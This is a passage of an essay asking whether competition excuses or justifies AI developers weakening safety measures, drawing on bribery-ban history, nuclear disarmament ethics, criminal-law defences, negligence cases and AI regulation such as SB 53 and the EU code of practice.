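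The best-known evidence that the bribery ban hurt American companies comes from Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995). Hines found that four separate indicators of American business in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American firms' competitive position without making bribery much less important to foreign business. That conclusion is the most damaging form of the level-playing-field argument against the ban.

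But Smarzynska and Wei, in *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment* (2000), point out that Hines's data covered only American multinationals, and that companies from countries that allowed bribes might have avoided corrupt places too. *Local Corruption and Global Capital Flows* (Wei, 2000) reports a comparison of investment from 12 countries into 45 others. An increase in corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's deterred investment as much as raising the corporate tax rate by 50 percentage points. But American investors were not significantly more averse to corruption than the rest.

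That weakens Hines's conclusion but doesn't refute it. A general dislike of corruption doesn't explain why American business in these countries fell specifically after 1977. And without the ban, American investors might have been less averse to corruption than others. Christensen and colleagues list other early studies on both sides, so the cost of complying alone in those years remains uncertain.

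Their own study compares investment before and after the mid-2000s, when American prosecutors began to pursue foreign companies in large numbers. Average investment flows from OECD countries to highly corrupt ones fell by about 2.9%, and American investment fell no more than that of other OECD countries. Company accounts also showed that foreign OECD companies within reach of American prosecutors, because they had a US stock market listing or US operations, cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16% more than companies outside that reach. This difference makes it more likely that American enforcement caused the decline.

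Companies from outside the OECD could have taken over the lost business. Some did invest more, but not enough to make up the difference. The study is therefore good evidence that a widely enforced rule needn't disadvantage the country that enforces it, but it can't show that a company loses nothing by obeying a rule its competitors ignore.

British experience suggests that a firm that refuses to bribe can lose out. According to Christensen and colleagues, a 2017 study by Stefan Zeume found that the UK Bribery Act reduced the value of British companies with operations in highly corrupt countries and raised the value of competitors without British connections. Even a rule shared by many countries can leave some competitors unbound. D'Souza's *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2012) found that exports from countries bound by the convention to more corrupt countries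 fell after it took effect, and exporters in other countries could try to take that trade.

### The United States loosens its own rule

The complaint about competitors persisted even after evidence showed that foreign companies were facing the same penalties. Christensen and colleagues quote an interview in which Donald Trump said companies from every other country "do what they have to do" and called the American ban "a horrible law". On 10 February 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), argued that national security depends on American companies gaining commercial advantages around the world, whereas Congress had cited national security in 1977 as a reason to stop them from paying bribes.

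The pause ended with new guidelines on 9 June 2025. Anders, Savarese and Flodr (2025) explain in *DOJ Announces New Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement Guidelines* that these aimed to reduce burdens on American companies abroad and focus enforcement on conduct that undermines US interests. The Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) repeats the order's objection to punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations". That comes close to saying that everyone does it. But although the policy made punishment less likely, bribery remained illegal.

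By March 2026, Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) judged that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of sanctions had weakened American enforcement. Enforcement has nevertheless continued. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 October the Justice Department announced the guilty plea of a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company, who had conspired to bribe foreign officials for business in Latin America. The case is old, as the company itself settled in 2012. On 16 November the department announced its first case under a newer law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

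The United States has loosened enforcement, but other countries have not simply followed. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European governments are committed to upholding the rules without American involvement, but also describes obstacles. If they do uphold the rules, the convention will have survived a loss of enthusiasm in the United States, which did the most to create it.

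### How far the comparison with AI goes

A company that refuses to pay a bribe avoids wronging the citizens the official serves, whatever its competitors do. Some AI precautions are similar. A developer that keeps its agents from breaking into hospital computers protects the hospitals they would have attacked, even if rivals' agents attack others. But other precautions work only if every developer adopts them, so a company that alone delays a capability anyone can get elsewhere may protect nobody.

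The stakes also differ. An exporter that loses a contract usually loses money and perhaps some jobs. A careful developer that falls behind might lose the chance to build defences against a catastrophe, or to influence how others build AI. That gives it an argument for staying competitive that most exporters lack, but it has to show that it would lose that chance and not just market share. The stakes also count against cutting corners, because a developer's mistake could do far more harm than a badly built hospital.

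The United States eventually enforced its bribery ban against foreign companies that had operations or stock market listings in America, so it didn't have to wait for every other government to prosecute bribery. A government could likewise require safety tests from any company that sells AI in its market, wherever that company is based. This would reduce the disadvantage to careful developers at home, though it wouldn't apply to companies that do no business there. Developers can lobby for such a law, as General Electric lobbied for the anti-bribery treaty.

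The timing is less encouraging, because the convention came twenty years after the American ban, and prosecutors took nearly ten more to pursue foreign companies in earnest. Exporters could survive that wait partly because officials hardly enforced the ban against them. If a government passed a strict AI safety law but left it unenforced until other countries agreed, developers would keep their competitive position, but the public would get very little protection in the meantime.

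## What did the debate on unilateral nuclear disarmament establish?

An exporter that refuses to bribe risks losing contracts, whereas a country that gives up its nuclear weapons unilaterally risks attack or conquest. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening devastating retaliation. Some philosophers argued that the United States or Britain should disarm even if the Soviet Union did not. Rossi (2023), in *The Case For and Against Nuclear Disarmament*, still asks students whether adversaries' likely reactions change what it is right to do, and whether people must do their part when they have no guarantee that others will.

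### Counting the expected deaths

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Douglas Lackey compared the consequences of three policies for the United States and argued for disarmament. Under superiority, the country would seek the ability to win by striking first. Under equivalence, it would keep the ability to retaliate but neither seek nor threaten a first strike. Under disarmament, it would give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Lackey described the chances in words instead of percentages.

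| Policy | A first strike, answered or not | All-out nuclear war | Soviet aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Fifty-fifty | Fifty-fifty | Small |
| Equivalence | Small | Small | Moderate |
| Disarmament | Moderate | Zero | Fifty-fifty |

A disarmed America is more likely to suffer a nuclear strike than one that practises equivalence, but it can't fire back, so the strike can't become an all-out war. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack. Deterrence therefore saves lives on balance only if an attack on a disarmed America is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence, and Lackey did not believe that it was.

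Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war 150 million. If deterrence carries a 2% chance of war, its expected death toll is 3 million. Disarmament has a lower expected toll as long as the chance of attack stays below 30%. Its toll is 2 million if that chance is 20%, and 4 million if it is 40%. Soviet ruthlessness affects this calculation only by raising the chance of attack. If it raised that chance enough, Lackey would have to favour deterrence.

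Gregory Kavka, who expressed doubts about unilateral disarmament in 1983, did not think a calculation like this could plausibly settle the matter. He thought deterrence carried a smaller risk of the greater disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. When people can rank the disasters and the risks but can't put reliable numbers on them, he proposed, they should choose the option least likely to lead to either disaster. Under this rule, a ship's captain would avoid a strait where ships often sink and lose half their crew, and choose one where ships rarely sink but lose their whole crew when they do. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible.

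His advice makes sense only if the two disasters are of roughly similar size. Jeff McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, thought they were not, because nuclear war could prevent future generations from existing. He would have accepted a higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a similar reduction in the chance of nuclear war. He thought American deterrence had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about 30 years, through false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons and an arms race in which each side feared a first strike. Forty years have passed without such a war, but this is only slight evidence against his estimate, since a country that runs a 20% risk will escape it four times out of five. He claimed only that disarming would be better than the deterrence of the time, and allowed that a much smaller arsenal might be better still.

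Neither Kavka nor McMahan offers much help to a developer that fears losing customers. Lost sales are not a disaster on the scale either has in mind, so Kavka would advise such a developer to make a catastrophe less likely. To use his argument for pressing ahead, the developer would have to show that a rival's lead would itself be a disaster.

Lackey also objected to deterrence on behalf of bystanders. In 1985 the five countries that practised it had 33% of the world's population. Lackey borrowed the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that imposing a risk on people is fair only if they can impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do with one another. Countries without nuclear weapons could not do this. He dismissed the suggestion that the United States had made the world safer by never starting a preventive war, saying that a driver can't claim special credit for staying sober.

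### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The calculations leave out what deterrence requires people to intend. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation knows that doing so would be wrong. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, sees little moral difference between the country that attacks first and the one that attacks second.

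Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do something you know to be wrong. Kavka argues that this nation should still intend to retaliate, because the intention will probably prevent the attack and therefore the retaliation. An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but this one affects the adversary before anyone acts. He adds that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention, since such a leader would know of conclusive reasons against ever carrying it out. It might even be right for the leader to become a worse person to be able to make the threat sincerely.

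David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) describes two ways out of the paradox. Kenny concludes that forming the intention is wrong, while the philosopher David Gauthier concludes that carrying it out is right. Kavka accepts neither conclusion. He expects few real cases to fit his description exactly, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

A developer could similarly threaten to drop its safety tests if its rivals drop theirs, hoping to deter them. Kavka's argument would support making the threat only if the threat were likely to work and the developer could not bluff instead. Even then, the argument would give the developer no reason to drop its tests once its rivals had dropped theirs.

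### An absolute prohibition

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, conclude that no country can justify a deterrent that depends on a threat to kill innocent people. Grisez (1982) had already set out the main steps in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*. He argues that it is always wrong to choose to kill the innocent, meaning people who are not engaged in crime or war, whatever their personal morals. Someone who is ready to kill them under certain conditions has already made that choice. For example, a terrorist who will set off a bomb unless the authorities meet his demands is morally a murderer, even if he hopes they will give in. American policy included a readiness to kill millions of Soviet civilians, so he concludes that it was wrong even if nobody ever fired a missile.

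Bluffing does not solve the problem because, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, submarine crews must really intend to fire if ordered to, even if the president has secretly decided never to retaliate. According to Grisez, aiming only at military targets does not solve it either if the threat still works by endangering civilians. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that some American weapons are now far more accurate and can explode with much less force, so a threat to use them need not depend on killing civilians in the same way.

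Grisez called it a "mere rationalization" to justify American intentions by pointing to equally murderous Soviet ones. He expected the Soviet Union to reduce a disarmed West to "puppet status", but still thought the West had to disarm. On his view, the adversary's conduct is irrelevant to whether the nuclear threat is permissible, although it may affect how much the country suffers for giving it up.

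Grisez also rejected keeping the weapons until both sides agreed to disarm. He argued that a government can tolerate other people's wrongdoing, for instance by permitting religions it thinks false, but not its own, because it is choosing to continue it. The American Catholic bishops were more lenient, giving deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" in 1983. Grisez's objection would apply to a developer that admitted its conduct was wrong in itself but promised to stop once a law bound its rivals too.

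Michael Walzer, whose views the review also discusses, would lift the prohibition in an extreme emergency, when a totalitarian regime threatens the survival of liberal civilisation. So for Walzer, an adversary's conduct can permit what is otherwise prohibited, but only if it threatens something about as bad as a Nazi victory. Sterba considers a weaker claim that leaders might make, that they may threaten or bluff retaliation because nobody can believe the other superpower when it says its strategy is defensive.

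McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the argument about intentions was a mistake. In *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), he imagines two small nuclear powers. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia think retaliation would be wrong and have deliberately not decided what they would do. Their enemies sense this hesitation, so Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to be attacked, and its leaders are more likely overall to fire their weapons. Yet the argument about intentions condemns only Sinceria.

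McMahan concludes that the moral objection to deterrence is the risk that somebody will use the weapons. He holds that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks its being done in one's name. He allows that this objection could be outweighed if the alternative had much worse consequences. The table shows what a developer should ask about its rivals under each view.

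| View | Role of the adversary's conduct | Matching question for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lackey | A fact that changes the chance of attack | Does our restraint make a catastrophe more or less likely? |
| Kavka | A fact, and the reason for making a threat | Would a threat from us change what they do? |
| Walzer | A source of permission, in extreme emergencies only | Do they threaten the survival of a free society? |
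| Finnis, Boyle and Grisez | Irrelevant | None about rivals, only whether the act is wrong in itself |
| McMahan | A fact that may outweigh a strong objection | Would holding back be very much worse than going on? |

### Britain's weapons

A country with a nuclear-armed ally has an easier choice. McMahan (1981), in *British nuclear weapons*, argues that Britain should disarm unilaterally, strengthen its conventional forces and rely on the United States to deter nuclear blackmail. In the London Review of Books in 1982, he reached the same conclusion about Britain's arsenal from an opponent's premises. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wanted Britain to keep its nuclear weapons. But he thought that they mattered only as part of NATO's arsenal, and that NATO had far more nuclear weapons than it needed and ought to spend more on conventional forces.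 McMahan replied that Britain could therefore scrap its nuclear weapons and spend the money on soldiers and tanks.

Zuckerman answered that a nuclear-armed country could not reasonably disarm so far that a nuclear-armed adversary could use nuclear threats as a political tool. He personally thought a country needed enough weapons to destroy about ten of its adversary's main cities. This is a better argument for American weapons than for British ones, because the Soviet Union would still have had to worry about America's weapons if Britain had disarmed.

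McMahan's case for British disarmament therefore depends more on the claim that Britain's weapons added little than on a willingness to suffer for principle. Critics could also accuse Britain of benefiting from American threats that McMahan thought wrong. The question about contribution is the useful part for an AI developer, because a company well behind the leaders can't easily argue that the world depends on its staying in the race.

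### Small steps that invite a response

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a middle course in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A country following it would:

- announce a small conciliatory step in advance, explain its purpose and invite the adversary to respond with a step of its own;
- take the step on schedule, whether or not the adversary has promised anything, and continue with further steps for a while even without a response;
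- choose steps that the adversary can check;
- keep its ability to retaliate throughout;
- take bigger steps if the adversary responds, and resist firmly if it tries to exploit them.

Each of Osgood's steps is small enough that a country would not be in serious danger if it misjudged its adversary, as it could be after complete disarmament. The approach also differs from matching, because the country goes first and does not give up if the adversary once fails to reciprocate. Two countries that only match each other will keep racing if they start by racing. In an assurance game, a player does better by holding back only if its rival is likely enough to do the same, and Osgood's steps are a way for suspicious rivals to become confident of that.

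A developer could announce, for example, that outsiders will test its next two models for four weeks each before release, and that it will extend the testing period to eight weeks for later models if two rivals begin similar tests. It would have to carry out the first two tests whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research has some of these features, since it is small, public and open to extension. The decision would fit Osgood's approach better if Anthropic tied longer waits to particular steps by its rivals.

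### Four steps that countries took alone

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press published his speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon said that he was stopping production of strategic bombers. On 5 August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the episode as a test of this kind of approach in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967).

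The result was encouraging, but neither superpower gave up much. Both had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, and both went on testing underground. Talks on a ban had already been under way for years. Kennedy could accept the risk because the United States could detect a Soviet atmospheric test from far away and then resume its own. An earlier informal halt collapsed in September 1961 when the Soviet Union started testing again, and the United States resumed testing underground two weeks later.

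On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without making Soviet restraint a condition. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in April 1972 both superpowers signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme. From about 1973 much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

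This is the clearest of the four examples of defection. The convention had no inspection system, and American restraint did not reassure the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. But it's hard to see what the United States would have gained by keeping its own biological weapons. They would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, because that required vaccines, antibiotics and early detection. The United States also still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet cheating gave it a reason to improve its defences and demand inspections, but little reason to match the Soviet programme. Similarly, a developer that removes the safeguards from its own model does not protect anyone from a rival's unguarded one.

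The American and Soviet withdrawals of 1991 are the best example of rapid reciprocation. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and the ground-launched ones included about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps for a larger arsenal, which outsiders estimated at between 12,000 and 22,000 tactical warheads. By comparison, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July.

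Bush acted without waiting for a promise, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union was falling apart, an attempted coup in August had made both governments worry about who would control Soviet weapons, and the United States had less use for short-range weapons in Europe. Moving quickly also meant that neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not carrying out all its pledges. Thousands of weapons still left service, so an imperfect response can be much better than none.

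South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given up all of them. It had built six bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them, soon after he took office in 1989. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not admit to having had the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors then checked its account.

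But South Africa did not face a nuclear-armed rival when it disarmed. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola under an agreement signed in December 1988, the Cold War was ending, and the government was preparing to give up power. South Africa disarmed in secret, so it could not have been inviting anyone to follow. Its example shows that a country can give up a finished arsenal that no longer seems useful, but offers little guidance on what to do when a rival is racing. None of the four cases tested the complete disarmament that Lackey and Grisez wanted from a superpower with an armed opponent.

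### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows directly from nuclear strategy, describing a form of deterrence in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects non-proliferation as a model for AI policy, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Both works are mainly about policy, and the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits as a guide to what a single developer owes.

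The case for unilateral restraint is stronger for an AI developer than it was for a nuclear superpower. A country that disarms gives up a threat that may have been protecting it, but an unsafe model does not deter a rival from building another one. A missile can also serve its purpose without being launched, while a model has to be used to earn money and influence. A model can endanger its own developer even before release, although nuclear weapons can also endanger their owners through accidents and false alarms. The difference is smaller for models that can find security flaws or detect attacks, because giving those up could leave people without a defence.

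The absolute argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez is hard to apply to AI. They object to a threat that works only because it includes a willingness to kill innocent people. A developer that releases a risky model normally intends no deaths, and its plan would succeed better if nobody got hurt. McMahan's principle about risking wrongdoing fits better, although he was writing about deliberate killing and most AI catastrophes would be accidents or crimes by other people. His principle, unlike theirs, would also let a developer weigh the danger of falling behind.

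Limits on AI training are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can count silos and bombers, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if people first develop ways to check what specialised chips are doing without exposing secrets. Until then, biological weapons are probably a better comparison than missiles. Soviet scientists could hide their weapons work in ordinary-looking laboratories, and an anthrax leak from that work killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk.

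Companies also lack governments' strongest reason for deterrence, the duty to defend their citizens. Walzer's emergency concerns the survival of a political community, and a company's bankruptcy is not comparable. If a developer's country needs a powerful model before a hostile state has one, that is a reason for the government to act, and the government can weigh the danger to the public against the danger from abroad. A developer can't use national defense to justify competing with another company in the same country, because one government can regulate both.

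## Does competitive pressure justify weaker safety or only excuse it?

A developer that can't claim to be defending its country may still say that competition left it no choice. That plea could be a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, or only an excuse, which lessens the blame. The philosopher J. L. Austin examined the difference in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956).

Austin noticed that a plea of provocation can be either an excuse or a justification. A man who hits back after an insult may mean that he lost control of himself, or that the other man deserved it. A company that blames its rivals could likewise mean that the pressure overwhelmed its judgement, or that their conduct entitled it to do the same. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both clear someone of blame, and that people have found it hard to agree on exactly how they differ.

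Whether competition justifies weaker safety or only excuses it still matters in practice. If competition only excuses switching off a safeguard, the developer's engineers have a good reason to refuse to help, and the developer is obliged to apologize, repair any harm, and try to escape the competitive pressure.

Austin also thought that whether an excuse is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Inattention may excuse treading on a snail, but not treading on a baby. A developer would therefore need a much better excuse for skipping a test for biological weapons than for letting its spam filter go out of date.

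### Duress and necessity

Criminal law has two defences that resemble the plea of competitive pressure. A defendant pleads duress when somebody threatened to harm him unless he committed the crime, and necessity when he committed it to avoid a greater evil. Lawyers usually treat duress as an excuse and necessity as a justification, though courts do not always keep them apart.

The House of Lords set out strict conditions for duress in *R v Hasan* (2005). The threat must be of death or serious injury to the defendant or someone close to him, and he must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. English law also requires that a person of reasonable firmness might have given in. Hasan said that a violent drug dealer had forced him to commit a burglary. The Lords held that people who choose to associate with violent criminals lose the defence if they ought to have foreseen such threats. Duress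 is never a defence to murder in English law.

LegalFly's *Case Summary R v Dudley and Stephens 1884* describes the leading case on necessity. After a shipwreck and about 20 days adrift, Captain Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the dying cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate his body. A third man refused to take part. The jury found that the two men would probably have died if they had not killed and eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them.

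Lord Coleridge, in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), ruled that killing Parker was murder. He accepted that the men had faced a terrible temptation but denied that temptation was necessity. He reasoned that Parker had not threatened them and that a person's duty is sometimes to die. He also objected that the defence would leave the judgment of necessity "to him who is to profit by it".

He admitted that judges must often set standards they could not reach themselves, and he left any mercy to the Crown. The Crown reduced the death sentences to six months in prison. In law the men had no defence, but the reduced sentence suggests the Crown thought they had a partial excuse.

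English courts have since allowed necessity in at least one case where somebody died. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins because both would otherwise die, although the operation would kill the weaker girl. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the judges, required that the act be necessary to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than necessary, and cause no harm out of proportion to the evil avoided.

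### What a company under pressure could plead

The table shows how these legal conditions apply to a developer that drops an important safeguard under each of three kinds of pressure. The conditions serve here as a moral guide, since a company would seldom face a criminal charge for such a decision.

| Condition | Lost revenue | Lost staff | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is death or serious injury | No | No | No |
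| There is no reasonable way out | Rarely, since it can cut costs or accept lower profits | Rarely, since it can pay more or take on less work | Sometimes, if nobody will lend to it or buy it |
| A reasonably firm person might give in | Perhaps, if the loss is very large | Perhaps | Yes |
| The company did not choose to expose itself | No | No | Usually not |
| Giving in does less harm than holding out | Only if the safeguard does little | Only if the safeguard does little or the staff do vital safety work | Only if the company's survival protects other people |

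The threat of bankruptcy comes closest to justifying weaker safety, but bankruptcy doesn't always end a company's work. A court may let the company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts, or another company may buy its models and hire its staff. A developer would therefore have to show what the world would lose if the company changed hands.

The condition about chosen exposure is harder to apply to a developer entering a lawful market than to someone joining a gang. The developer might not have foreseen how reckless its rivals would become. But it has less excuse if it entered when the race was already obvious and then added to the pressure on itself by promising investors rapid growth and signing contracts with penalties for late delivery.

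Planning weakens an excuse further. A company whose safety policy includes an exception for when rivals are careless made that decision calmly, perhaps years before it has to act, so it can't later say that the pressure overwhelmed its judgement. Such an exception needs a justification, and Anthropic and OpenAI try to give one when they argue about the overall level of risk.

An employee may have a better excuse than the employer. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to sign off on an unfinished safety test by Friday or lose her job, and losing it would mean leaving the country. She should refuse if people's lives are at stake, but most of us would judge her less harshly than the executives who set the deadline, because they had lawyers, a board and several months to find an alternative.

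### When a whole trade is careless

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand rejected an argument that an AI developer might make, that a company can't be careless if it does what everyone else in its industry does. The case concerned two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed a forecast of worsening weather, and each tug lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing an earlier and milder forecast.

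Only one tug line on that coast supplied its crews with radios, but Hand still held the owner of the two tugs liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that a trade can never set its own standard of care, however persuasive its habits. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

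The case did not need so strong a principle. Hand found no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and some did not. He thought a court could at least say in such a case that those who had them were right, "and the others too slack". This is encouraging for a careful developer, because keeping a safeguard helps to show that its rivals could have kept theirs, and dropping it would remove some of the evidence against them.

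The barges were also unfit for the voyage, with pumps that failed when needed. The tugs' owner still had to pay half the damages for each lost barge and was jointly liable with the barge owner for the cargo. The barge owner's carelessness reduced what the tugs' owner owed for the barges but did not cancel its duty.

### What negligence law allows

Hand's reasoning still matters for AI because, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, American regulation of the most capable models is weak, and tort law largely governs them for now. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, as the main basis for liability.

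Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive. They expect courts to be especially reluctant to defer to AI standards, which are appearing before the industry has much experience of accidents. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's reasoning directly to AI, arguing that developers that have safety logs and risk assessments must act on them, as tug owners had to use available radios.

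If a developer follows its rivals in abandoning a safeguard, an injured person who sues it loses one useful argument but can still win. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken. A developer that once called a safeguard essential will find it awkward to tell a jury that it was unnecessary.

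Rivals' conduct can also affect what counts as reasonable. In a later case, Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a monitor costs 20 million dollars a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of 10 billion dollars in damage. It prevents 100 million dollars of expected harm a year, so reasonable care requires it. Then suppose rivals switch their monitors off, and the developer loses 150 million dollars a year in profits by keeping its own on. If those profits count as part of the burden, the total is 170 million dollars, which exceeds the expected harm, and the developer may switch the monitor off.

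But most of that 150 million has only moved to rivals, whose customers still get AI agents. The loss to society is much smaller, perhaps just the inconvenience of a slower service. If we count the harm to everyone, we should weigh it against society's loss rather than the developer's, and that comparison favors keeping the monitor on. A developer that treats every lost sale as a cost of safety gives its shareholders' interests more weight than the public's.

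### California's SB 53 and the EU code

California's SB 53, reproduced by AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals with the problem mainly by requiring disclosure. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state relies on transparency and reporting instead of directly mandating how companies operate.

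California's SB 53 lets a developer lower its precautions because rivals have lowered theirs, provided it rewrites its framework and publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

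SB 53 is stricter about the argument that information is already available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind these companies build). A developer may therefore discount information found in a library, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. The law also leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer that has fully followed its framework. Amodei wants federal law to work the same way. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

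The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if the risks from *that model* are acceptable. The code often calls for measures that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. If every developer lowered its standards, accepted practice might get worse, but the best available methods would not.

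A signatory may do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, so it can't choose a careless rival's model.

The code does relax one duty because of what others have done. A developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. That seems reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption doesn't extend to the safeguards that stop a model from causing harm. A greater weakness of the code is that each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

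OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a reckless release by a rival in 2026 would not make OpenAI's model look safer. The exception for careless rivals is in the separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could use the exception to relax those extra practices, but not to escape its legal duties.

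### What competition licenses

The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a better moral defence of competitive behaviour than the claim that everyone does it. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that competition permits some conduct that would otherwise be objectionable. A bakery may open opposite an older one and ruin its owner by selling better bread for less. Neighbours don't normally try to destroy each other's livelihoods, but society allows bakers to do so because price competition gives everyone better and cheaper bread.

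Because the permission comes from those benefits, it covers only ways of winning that help produce them. Heath argues that firms should not profit from market failures, such as costs that fall on outsiders or dangers customers can't see. The new bakery may not save money by dumping its waste in a stream or using flour it knows is contaminated, even if the old bakery does both.

An AI developer may compete by cutting its prices, hiring a rival's best researchers and trying to release a better model first, but it may not make its model cheaper by skipping a test that protects the public, because the people who bear the extra risk have no say in the price. Rivals that skip the test compete unfairly, but a developer that copies them exploits the same market failure.

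Etye Steinberg objected in 2017 that Heath's approach does not apply to real markets, which have many failures at once. By the theorem of the second best, a firm that avoids one of those failures may not make the market more efficient. This is a fair objection to deriving all of business ethics from efficiency. It is a weaker defense of a developer that endangers strangers, who could complain even if the market worked perfectly in every other way.

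### Does competition make people behave worse?

An excuse is stronger if most people would have given in to the same pressure. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how markets affect morals in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. Participants could take 10 euros and let a healthy young mouse die, or give up the money and save the mouse. When people decided alone, 46% chose the money. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, which they would get only if the mouse died, 72% of sellers were willing to let it die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%.

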